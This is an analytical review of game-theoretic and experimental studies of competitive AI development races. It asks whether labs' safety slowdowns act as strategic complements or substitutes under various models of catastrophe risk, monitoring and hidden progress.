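Gan combines a logit contest with shared catastrophe risk and assigns numerical values to both. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets 5%, and the lab chooses one share for capability research that applies for the whole period.

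A catastrophe is more likely if a lab reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. Slowing down gives that knowledge time to build up, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. In Gan's main example the first effect is larger, so slowing down reduces the danger. Without any learning about safety, slowing down would increase the danger, and neither racing labs nor an industry-wide rule would slow development.

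Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. For three labs the required reduction has three parts:

- Discounting makes later profits worth less and accounts for 0.25 percentage points.
- The hazard externality adds 0.5. One lab's speed endangers all three labs, but it counts only its own loss.
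- The contest adds 7.5, because a month's delay also gives the lab's rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times what a common rule would require. That rule sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, so it takes everyone's losses into account and leaves the labs' odds unchanged.

| Regime | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
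|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% can still be a large amount of computing power, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By month 69, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than its entire stock at the start.

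Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. But if labs instead first counted all the harm their own research might do, they would cut their research share to 3.1% even with the contest in place, and the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The contest and labs' neglect of harm make each other worse, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm needs only a third as much private gain to justify the same speed.

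The 18 months and the 75% risk are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would choose a 50% research share. At that strength, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. The model shows how a common rule would change the outcome of the same trade-offs, but it can't show that the contest drives real labs.

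The results are also sensitive to the other inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 points instead of 69, and the contest explains an average of 44% of that gap over the two orders, down from 65%. If the risk is below about 12%, or a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, labs don't choose the 50% share however strong or weak the contest is.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

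In Gan's model, the three labs would break a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan also calculates what happens if one lab keeps to a lower share anyway and the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
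| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow only slightly. Even in the last row, Gan's formula puts their arrival at about 20 months instead of 18. If they had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%. So of the 18-point reduction in risk, the restrained lab's own slowdown accounts for about 14 points and its rivals' response for 4.

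Gan warns that rivals' responses "need not reinforce restraint". In the main example, a tiny slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others because each lab starts with a one-in-three chance of winning, which is exactly the chance at which speed is most valuable. If one lab slows drastically, each rival's chance rises to about 49%, and by Gan's formula an extra month of lead then adds about 9% less to that rival's expected payoff than before.

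The picture changes if labs can't fine-tune their speed. Suppose that each must choose between the racing pace of 18 months and the common-rule pace of 69. Gan's main figures then give these payoffs, measured in multiples of the value of a lab's own business:

| Rivals that have slowed | Payoff from slowing | Payoff from racing | Gain from slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.48 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | −0.38 |
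| 2 | 1.59 | 2.24 | −0.66 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which slowing is a strategic substitute. All three labs would do much better if they all slowed, but each loses more by slowing when the others have slowed than when they are racing. The fine on racing needed to keep the last lab in a joint slowdown is almost five times the fine needed to persuade the first lab to slow alone.

Both answers come from the same payoffs. When rivals slow, everyone's chance of survival rises, which makes the prize worth more. If a lab can adjust its speed freely, better survival raises the costs and benefits of a little more speed by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the lab's best speed, but if the lab must choose between two fixed speeds, better survival widens the gap between their payoffs. So whether slowing is a strategic complement can depend on whether the proposal is to slow a little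 or to stop racing altogether.

### More labs and open source

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given pace stays the same. Labs put 11% of their computing power into research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four, which is all the computing power not used for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four. If each extra lab instead adds its own full share of danger, the share of computing power going to research can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

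Labs also race harder when safety improves. If safety research were 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace. But the labs would raise their research share to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but labs would undo part of that gain by racing harder.

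Open source has the opposite effect if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because each lab's research speeds up all the labs together, and the danger it adds grows in proportion to the time it saves. Self-interested labs would then choose the same 69-month pace as under the common rule.

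Slowing is a perfect substitute in this case, because only the labs' average research matters. If one of the three stopped, the others would raise their shares from 0.06% to 0.09% and keep the average the same. This would do no harm, because the average is already at the level that suits them all. An industry can therefore be slow even when slowing isn't a complement. But in practice, releases come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish, so Gan treats this result as a benchmark.

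### When firms choose between speed and safety

Gan holds safety effort fixed, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. For example, if winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a firm expects 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 from its own AGI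 and −1.8 from a rival's.

Whether a joint halt is stable depends on the risk a firm would choose if it were the only one still building AGI, which may be much lower than the risk when many firms are racing. If the risk stayed the same, no firm would want to build AGI once the others had stopped, and the game would be a stag hunt. But a firm without rivals could be more careful. If that cut the risk to 5%, AGI would be worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 to it, and it would go ahead.

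The model's results for smaller changes of pace are more encouraging than Gan's. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public AI project that puts safety first could have the same effect on private firms.

The number of firms also affects whether limits on computing power help. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. According to the University of Chicago, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

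### Learning from a rival's release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the decision to release a system, where information matters as well as market share. Two firms can each release now or spend a period testing first. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market later. A firm that releases an unsafe system is liable for damages and then withdraws the system.

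If testing is perfect, the two gains are easy to write down. Let C be the loss that a firm expects from releasing alone without testing, and F the later profit it expects from being first. If both release early, they split the market, and the model assumes that each then bears half the loss. This gives:

- G1 = C − F
- G0 = C/2 − F
- K = C/2

Waiting is a strategic complement because a rival's early release halves the cost of doing the same. Suppose each system has a 40% chance of being unsafe, there is a 48% chance that both are safe, and liability is twice the profit from a safe system. If the first mover keeps 80% of the market and later profits count in full, C is 0.2 and F is about 0.14. G1 is then about 0.06 and G0 is about −0.04, so the game is a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out".

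If testing is poor and the two systems are likely to have the same faults, the incentive can reverse. Each firm may prefer to let the other release first and see what happens, so one firm's early release gives the other a reason to wait. Choi and colleagues find that this can lead to too little early release from the firms' own point of view.

Neither result applies easily to the worst dangers. Halving the loss makes sense for damages that depend on how many customers a firm has, but not for a catastrophe that harms everyone. Learning from a rival's mistake is possible only if the mistake is survivable.

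### Evidence from ordinary research spending

Theory allows either sign, and the best-known evidence on how firms actually respond to rivals' research comes from *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), which uses a panel of American firms. The paper separates two effects of other firms' research. Firms working on similar technology benefit from each other's discoveries, while firms selling similar products lose business to each other. The effects can be distinguished because two firms can use similar technology but sell different products, or the reverse.

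Firms in the same field often raise research spending together because new opportunities have appeared, which can look like a response to rivals. To separate the two effects, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that other firms gained more from shared knowledge than they lost in business, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

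These results don't determine the sign of K. A firm that loses business to a rival's research is better off when the rival slows, but its own gain from slowing may not change. In Bloom and colleagues' framework, the firm's response could go either way, because the two effects can work in opposite directions. When rivals slow, a lab that relies on their discoveries to make its own research productive has less reason to spend, while a lab that mainly competes with them for customers may have an opportunity to win some.

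Frontier AI developers are close in both ways, since they use similar methods and sell similar products. But there are few of them, and the firms in the panel were adjusting ordinary research budgets, not deciding whether to hold back a technology that might cause a catastrophe. A comparable test for AI would need outside events that slowed one developer but not its rivals. With so few developers, even a good test would provide only a handful of observations.

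## Models in which rivals can see and answer a slowdown

Unlike the players in one-shot models, real developers can watch each other and change course. A developer may therefore hold back because it expects that if it races, its rival will race in response. This reason to slow doesn't depend on the sign of K.

When rivals can see and answer a slowdown, a prisoner's dilemma is easy to mistake for a stag hunt, because developers in both games can sincerely promise to slow if their rivals do. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure its rival was slowing and could race in secret. It would still slow in a stag hunt, but it would race in a prisoner's dilemma, where it slows only because its rival would otherwise find out it was racing.

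### Restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

If two developers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 and K = −1, each might slow until the other races, then race for good. Against this strategy, a developer that keeps slowing gets 3 each round, while one that races gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, slowing is at least as good as racing when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is one-half here.

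S doesn't appear in this condition, so K can have either sign. The condition depends on how much a developer gains before its rival reacts, T − R, compared with how much it loses in each round afterwards, R − P.

The choice between whole policies can still be a stag hunt. With δ at 0.8, the average payoffs per round are:

| Developer's own payoff | Rival slows until crossed | Rival always races |
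|---|---|---|
| Developer slows until crossed | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Developer always races | 1.8 | 1.0 |

A developer that adopts a policy of slowing conditionally gains 1.2 if its rival has adopted it too (G1) and loses 0.2 if its rival has not (G0 = −0.2). The difference, K, is 1.4. Because K is positive, the policy is a strategic complement, even though slowing in any single round is a strategic substitute. A developer should adopt the policy if it thinks there is at least a 14% chance that its rival has done so.

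The threat works only while there is still time to carry it out. δ is low if developers are impatient or if the race may end soon. In this example, the threat is too weak to hold anyone back if there is more than a 50% chance that somebody wins outright before the next round.

### Waiting for safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) was an earlier step towards a model that plays out over time. In each period, two states choose whether to deploy a risky technology or wait. Their knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology is safe. Before that, a state can deploy the most capable version it can build or, at level 2, a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity as before, and both states lose 1 if there is a disaster.

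The states respond only to current levels of knowledge, so neither can punish the other for an earlier gamble. They may still hold back, because waiting can lead to a safe system. In numerical calculations, Stafford and colleagues found that a middle range of incentives produces a stag hunt, in which each state refrains from the riskier kinds of deployment if and only if it expects the other to refrain.

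The leader's choice now also depends on what it expects to happen if the laggard catches up. If it expects both states to be reckless then, it may deploy a weaker version early to end the race. If it expects both to be cautious, it can wait.

Safer technology can remove this caution. In an example with e = 0.3, both states deploy their most capable version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits until it has caught up. Above 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the leader also waits, and if the two draw level, both deploy only the weaker version. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

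### A race against a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Their model has four parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total of its past progress.
- A safety threshold, which stands for safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1.
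- There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, never falls as the distance above the threshold grows.
- A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB) at each moment. Since α is greater than β, both earn more when they advance together.

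Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. If a firm pauses above the threshold, its existing systems still create risk until safety catches up.

The hazard usually rises during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms. Two cutoffs then separate three regions. In the example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

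| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Always racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both always racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not always racing |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing together. Each firm's profit grows at rate α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace. If the hazard is smaller than the difference between these rates, both firms are better off racing.

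The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. It exceeds the lower cutoff because the rival's progress still erodes the firm's profit at the full rate. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle region exists only because each firm's progress lowers the other's profit.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows, because avoiding the danger until the rival catches up is worth more to the leader than the lead it loses.

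These results apply to firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold. Firms that remember past conduct could also threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to racing. The lower cutoff is therefore the same as before, and the threat can't sustain a slowdown that the firms would find worse than a race.

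### What the ability to respond changes

To see what responding adds, suppose that two level firms at the threshold had to fix their speeds forever. Let the hazard be 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the discount rate 3. The model's profit function then gives these payoffs, per unit of initial profit:

| Firm's own payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
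| Firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which K is about 0.07.

If the firms can respond to each other, a firm that breaks away leaves its rival behind, and the rival then races too. Breaking away therefore yields 0.345, compared with 0.417 when the rival can't respond and 0.400 from pacing. The rival's threat to race is credible because racing is in its own interest once it is behind.

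With a constant hazard, the fixed-speed game is a prisoner's dilemma throughout the middle region and a stag hunt above the upper cutoff. Letting rivals respond makes pacing stable in the prisoner's dilemma and removes the always-racing equilibrium from the stag hunt. If the hazard instead rises steadily from zero, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing against a rival that never responds yields almost exactly 0.400, which puts the fixed-speed game on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

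### One slowdown with two possible endings

That example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which puts it in the middle region. The leader starts at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. It tries pacing while the rival races, and the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too. Its trial slowdown yields 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along, because it has lost its lead in exchange for a short period of safety. If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown yields 0.3699 according to the paper's formulas.

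This is why the middle region resembles a stag hunt. The leader gains about 0.025 by slowing if its rival will later join in, and loses about 0.005 if it won't. Both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. The leader needs only a 17% chance that the rival will join in to justify slowing.

In both cases, the lagging firm races until it catches up with the leader. Only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger in this model, so the laggard can raise its profit by racing without adding any risk. Closing the gap also helps the laggard because a leader is less willing to wait for a rival that is far behind or slow to catch up.

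In this model, cooperation involves the laggard sprinting while the leader holds back, so an observer could mistake the sprint for a refusal to cooperate. The laggard's intentions become clear only once the two are level. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a laggard's systems are harmless. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard can cause the disaster itself, and the most reckless rival is one that hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology.

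Pacing also has to begin early enough. With the hazard constant at 0.9, two firms level with each other would pause to let safety catch up only if they were no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Above that, they would keep racing, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger for too long.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms that pace can then advance more quickly. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.8, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would then rule out always racing. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes labs race harder. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also have some reason to race harder, since racing becomes less dangerous, but this is outweighed by the fact that pacing slows them down less.

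However, cooperation between firms isn't always the safest outcome. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some parameters in the middle region, patient firms can both earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing. They would be cooperating to share the profits from taking risks.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies often have internal systems more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival can't see the capability until it is deployed. A firm that secretly races for a time L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

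For the example with a constant hazard, their condition gives the longest lag at which firms can still sustain pacing:

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.9, the longest lag at which cheating is not too tempting would give a cheater a lead of about 0.3. The cheater's profit would then be 36% higher than if its rival had kept level.

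Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing at any lag, because each prefers to pace as long as its rival does, whether or not it is observed. Below the cutoff, a firm's restraint depends on the response it expects from its rival, so secrecy can end it. Someone designing a slowdown would therefore want to know whether firms are pacing because they prefer to match a pacing rival or because they expect a response if they race. Hidden capabilities cause a different problem above the cutoff, where joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and the firms again face a stag hunt.

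Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals that discover they are close to each other may cut back on safety.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart. They also assume that danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. When the danger is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the game is again a stag hunt.

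If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they can avoid the bad outcome. At some level of capability, a firm would stop if its rival had just done so. A firm that reaches this level can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

This no longer has to happen if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. In one example, with a discount rate of 10% a year and a hazard of 1 a year (a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing), endless racing becomes an equilibrium if noticing takes more than 15 years on average. With a hazard of 0.6, the threshold falls to 7 years. Noticing that a leading AI company had stopped training new models would probably take far less time than either.

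Mistrust is a bigger obstacle in this model. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival might be a type that never stops, and that the average detection lag is two years. With the hazard at 1, the paper's formulas give the following results:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Only endless racing |
| 9% to 17% | Both immediate stopping and endless racing |
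| Above 17% | Immediate stopping, and others in which willing firms usually stop |

If the chance is 50%, two willing firms race forever at most 4% of the time in any equilibrium. These results require only modest trust, but they assume that the danger is extreme.

Faster detection can also make a joint stop harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 years, willing firms can still stop together on a set date. With a somewhat shorter lag, each would rather keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped, so the plan fails. A firm will risk stopping first only if the lag is below about 0.6 years. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it left firms with little to lose by waiting for proof but did not make it worthwhile to stop first.

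The paper also assumes that a second firm adds no danger. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if it did, a firm that stopped would make racing safer for its rival and might encourage the rival to race for longer. The same effect makes slowing a substitute when danger comes mainly from close competitors rushing.

### The suicide region

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion about rivals that would both suffer in a catastrophe. In that model, the first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and that player gains V while its rival gets almost nothing. Otherwise, both players lose D.

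Deploying first is better than being beaten when V is above I/π, but a player expects to gain from deploying only when V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because fear of being second makes a rational player deploy even though it expects to lose.

If I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, the suicide region runs from V = 1.25 to V = 6.25. At V = 3, deploying first yields −2.6 and letting the rival deploy yields −4, so the player deploys. Because of the cancellation effect, a worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, so the region widens.

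If neither player deployed, both would get 0, so G1 is positive throughout the suicide region. Tan's players are in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. The good equilibrium doesn't appear in the model because the model assumes the rival will accelerate.

Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a side that doesn't strike preserves the status quo. The smallest prize that would justify a first strike is then [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is also the upper limit of the suicide region. Fear of catastrophe deters an attack here because waiting keeps both sides safe.

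Tan's model also differs from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in its prize and timing. Tan's race ends with one irreversible deployment that gives the winner nearly everything, so the loser has no chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, and a firm that breaks away gains little before its rival can respond.

Both descriptions could fit the same race at different times. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm rivals while neither is close to deploying AGI. Near the end of the race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such end, so rivals always have time to respond.

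If frontier AI leads to a decisive advantage, the threat of retaliation will be weakest just before someone gains it. If both sides in a prisoner's dilemma knew that date in advance, each would expect the other to race in the last round, then in the round before, and restraint could unravel back to the present. RAND's repeated game avoids this by making the arrival of AGI random, but a laboratory's own forecasts might bring the problem back.

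Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the winner's gains. In the model, an equal split eliminates the suicide region because nobody gains by being first. Such an agreement could keep rivals from racing at the end, when the threat of retaliation no longer deters them, but only if the loser believed the winner would still honour it.

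## Experiments with people, AI systems and war games

Experiments can show how people behave in a known game and whether their behavior changes when the game does. They can't show which game AI developers are in, because the experimenter chooses the payoffs, and the payoffs determine the sign of K.

### A race between simulated teams

Han, Pereira and colleagues designed a race game in *To regulate or not* (2019) and later turned it into an experiment with people. In the original game, simulated players meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, so the simulation shows which behaviour spreads through a population.

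Two teams race towards "AI supremacy" in some field. A safe team needs a fixed number of rounds to get there and pays a small cost in each. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves s times as fast, where s is greater than 1. The teams share a modest market in every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize, which they split equally if they tie. An unsafe team has a probability p of losing everything it has earned.

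In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market. If each of two safe teams earns 1 per round on average, the model's payoffs are R = 1, S = 0, T = 2s(1 − p) and P = s(1 − p). K is then 1 − s(1 − p). With s at 1.5, this gives:

| Risk p | G1 | G0 | K | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.40 | −1.20 | −0.20 | Deadlock | Unsafe development |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.75 | 0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
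| 70% | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.55 | Stag hunt | Unsafe development |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.85 | Stag hunt | Safe development |

Han and colleagues call the range of risk from 33% to 78% the dilemma zone, because both teams would be better off if both developed AI safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Up to 67% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above that it is a stag hunt in which the population settles on the worse outcome. The upper limit of 78% is the risk at which a team would choose safety if it thought its rival had a 50% chance of doing the same. The infection argument for global games gives the same cutoff, so here imitation and private noise favour the same outcome.

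As in the RAND model, K reduces to R − P, so the simulation can't show whether safety is a complement for real developers.

More teams make safety harder to sustain. With five teams, joint safety is stable only when the risk exceeds 87%, compared with 67% for two teams, and safe development spreads only when the risk exceeds 94%. A group of five is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

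In a long race, the market in each round and the chance that an unsafe team is caught matter more than the distant prize. A team that is caught earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. If we leave out the risk of disaster, K equals −f²b/2 under Han and colleagues' payoffs, where f is the chance of being caught and b is the size of the market.

With their values of b = 4, a safety cost of 1 and s = 1.5, the gain from safety without inspections is −1.4 whether the rival is safe or unsafe. If unsafe teams have a 50% chance of being caught, the gain rises to −0.2 against a safe rival (G1) and 0.3 against an unsafe one (G0), which makes the game chicken. The gain rises more against an unsafe rival because two unsafe teams may both be caught, in which case neither gets the market. Inspections can therefore promote safety while making it a strategic substitute.

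Han and colleagues also tried sharing the disaster, so that a safe team loses some or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival fails. This made little difference in short races and led to slightly more unsafe development in long ones, because the safe team has already lost the race and has little left to lose. Sharing the disaster also lowers S without changing R, T or P, which raises K but makes being safe alone even less attractive.

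In a long race with no inspections and a 60% risk, a team needs to be 83% sure that its rival will be safe if only unsafe teams suffer, and 93% sure if the disaster takes everything from both. In this version, two unsafe teams are no more likely to cause a disaster than one. The result would be different if a second unsafe team added to the danger.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the same game on networks that determined which players competed with each other. Unsafe development became much less common when a few players had many rivals and most had few, but hardly changed when everyone had the same number of rivals. This is encouraging for a broad industry in which small firms imitate a few large ones, but it probably matters less at the frontier, where a handful of developers all compete with each other.

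### The same race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had people play this game. The researchers recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test before the race began. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant.

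In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, giving an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

Only a winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the treatment's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

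A single round is the deadlock described earlier: safety costs a player 1.4 whatever the rival does, so K is zero.

The prize and the setback change this over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. Both players therefore do better by being safe together than by being unsafe together only when p is above about 13%. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6(1 − p), and the rival expects 5.4. These totals give K = 53.6p.

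| Maximum risk | G1 | G0 | K | Game if players choose one policy for the whole race | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | −56 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 10 | −22 | 32 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 47 | −1 | 48 | Stag hunt | 56% |

If players had to choose one policy for the whole race, they would need to be 68% sure that their rival would develop safely before choosing to do the same in the 60% treatment, but only 3% sure in the 90% treatment. Yet they chose unsafe development equally often in both, although the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would lead to more safety. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either.

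One explanation is that players could change course during the race. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that one round carries a 10% risk and yields about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Always being safe is therefore never an equilibrium once players can respond to each other, and the stag hunt in the table exists only if players must choose between the two fixed policies.

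The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. In a model without interactions between the predictors, an unsafe choice by the rival more than doubled the odds that a participant would choose unsafely in the next round. K is zero within a round, so the round's own payoffs can't explain this apparent complementarity. Participants may have been trying to keep up in the race for the prize. They may also have been retaliating, as people often do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Similar behaviour by AI companies would be just as hard to interpret.

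The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had been safe in the previous round. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. When both players had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. In the model without interaction terms, players who were ahead also seemed slightly more likely to be unsafe. The researchers turned to these analyses after their original predictions failed, so the effect of falling behind needs a new test.

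The experiment also leaves out catastrophes that harm everyone. In the 90% treatment, a player could benefit from losing. Someone who was safe in the first round and then copied an always-unsafe rival would finish half a step behind, avoid any setback and earn about 17 points, while two always-unsafe players would average 7. In a real AI race, coming second wouldn't protect a developer from a shared catastrophe.

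Applying the setback to both players would do little to fix this. A safe loser has only about 5 points at stake, so K would rise only from 53.6p to 59p. A better test would start each participant with a large sum that either player's recklessness could destroy. It could then vary how much danger the second unsafe player adds, since that determines whether shared danger makes slowing a complement or a substitute.

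### A catastrophe threshold that nobody can locate

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran experiments in which groups had to act together to avoid crossing a threshold that would trigger a shared catastrophe. When people knew where the threshold was, the prisoner's dilemma of ordinary climate negotiations became a coordination game, and cooperation was "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made no real difference, but uncertainty about the threshold's location turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

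Suppose that each of five AI developers can slow down, which reduces its own payoff by 5 and adds 5 units of safety. If total safety falls below a threshold, a catastrophe reduces every developer's payoff by 20.

If everyone knows that the threshold is 25, the game is a stag hunt in which all five players must slow. If the other four slow, the fifth loses 5 by slowing but avoids a loss of 20, so it gains 15. If any of the other four races, the fifth loses 5 by slowing and achieves nothing.

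Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. Each developer that slows reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. It gains 2 from that reduction but still gives up 5 by slowing, so it loses 3 whatever the others do. All five would be better off slowing together, but racing is dominant and K is zero. The uncertainty removes the complementarity because no developer's contribution is decisive any more.

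| Loss from catastrophe | Threshold | Gain from slowing if all others slow | Gain if all others race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Known to be 25 | 15 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| 20 | Anywhere from 0 to 50 | −3 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | Known to be 25 | 95 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| 100 | Anywhere from 0 to 50 | 5 | 5 | Harmony |

If developers are risk-neutral, the severity of the catastrophe affects these payoffs only through its expected value, so a loss that is equally likely to be 10 or 30 has the same effect as a certain loss of 20. This fits the experimental finding that uncertainty about severity did little harm.

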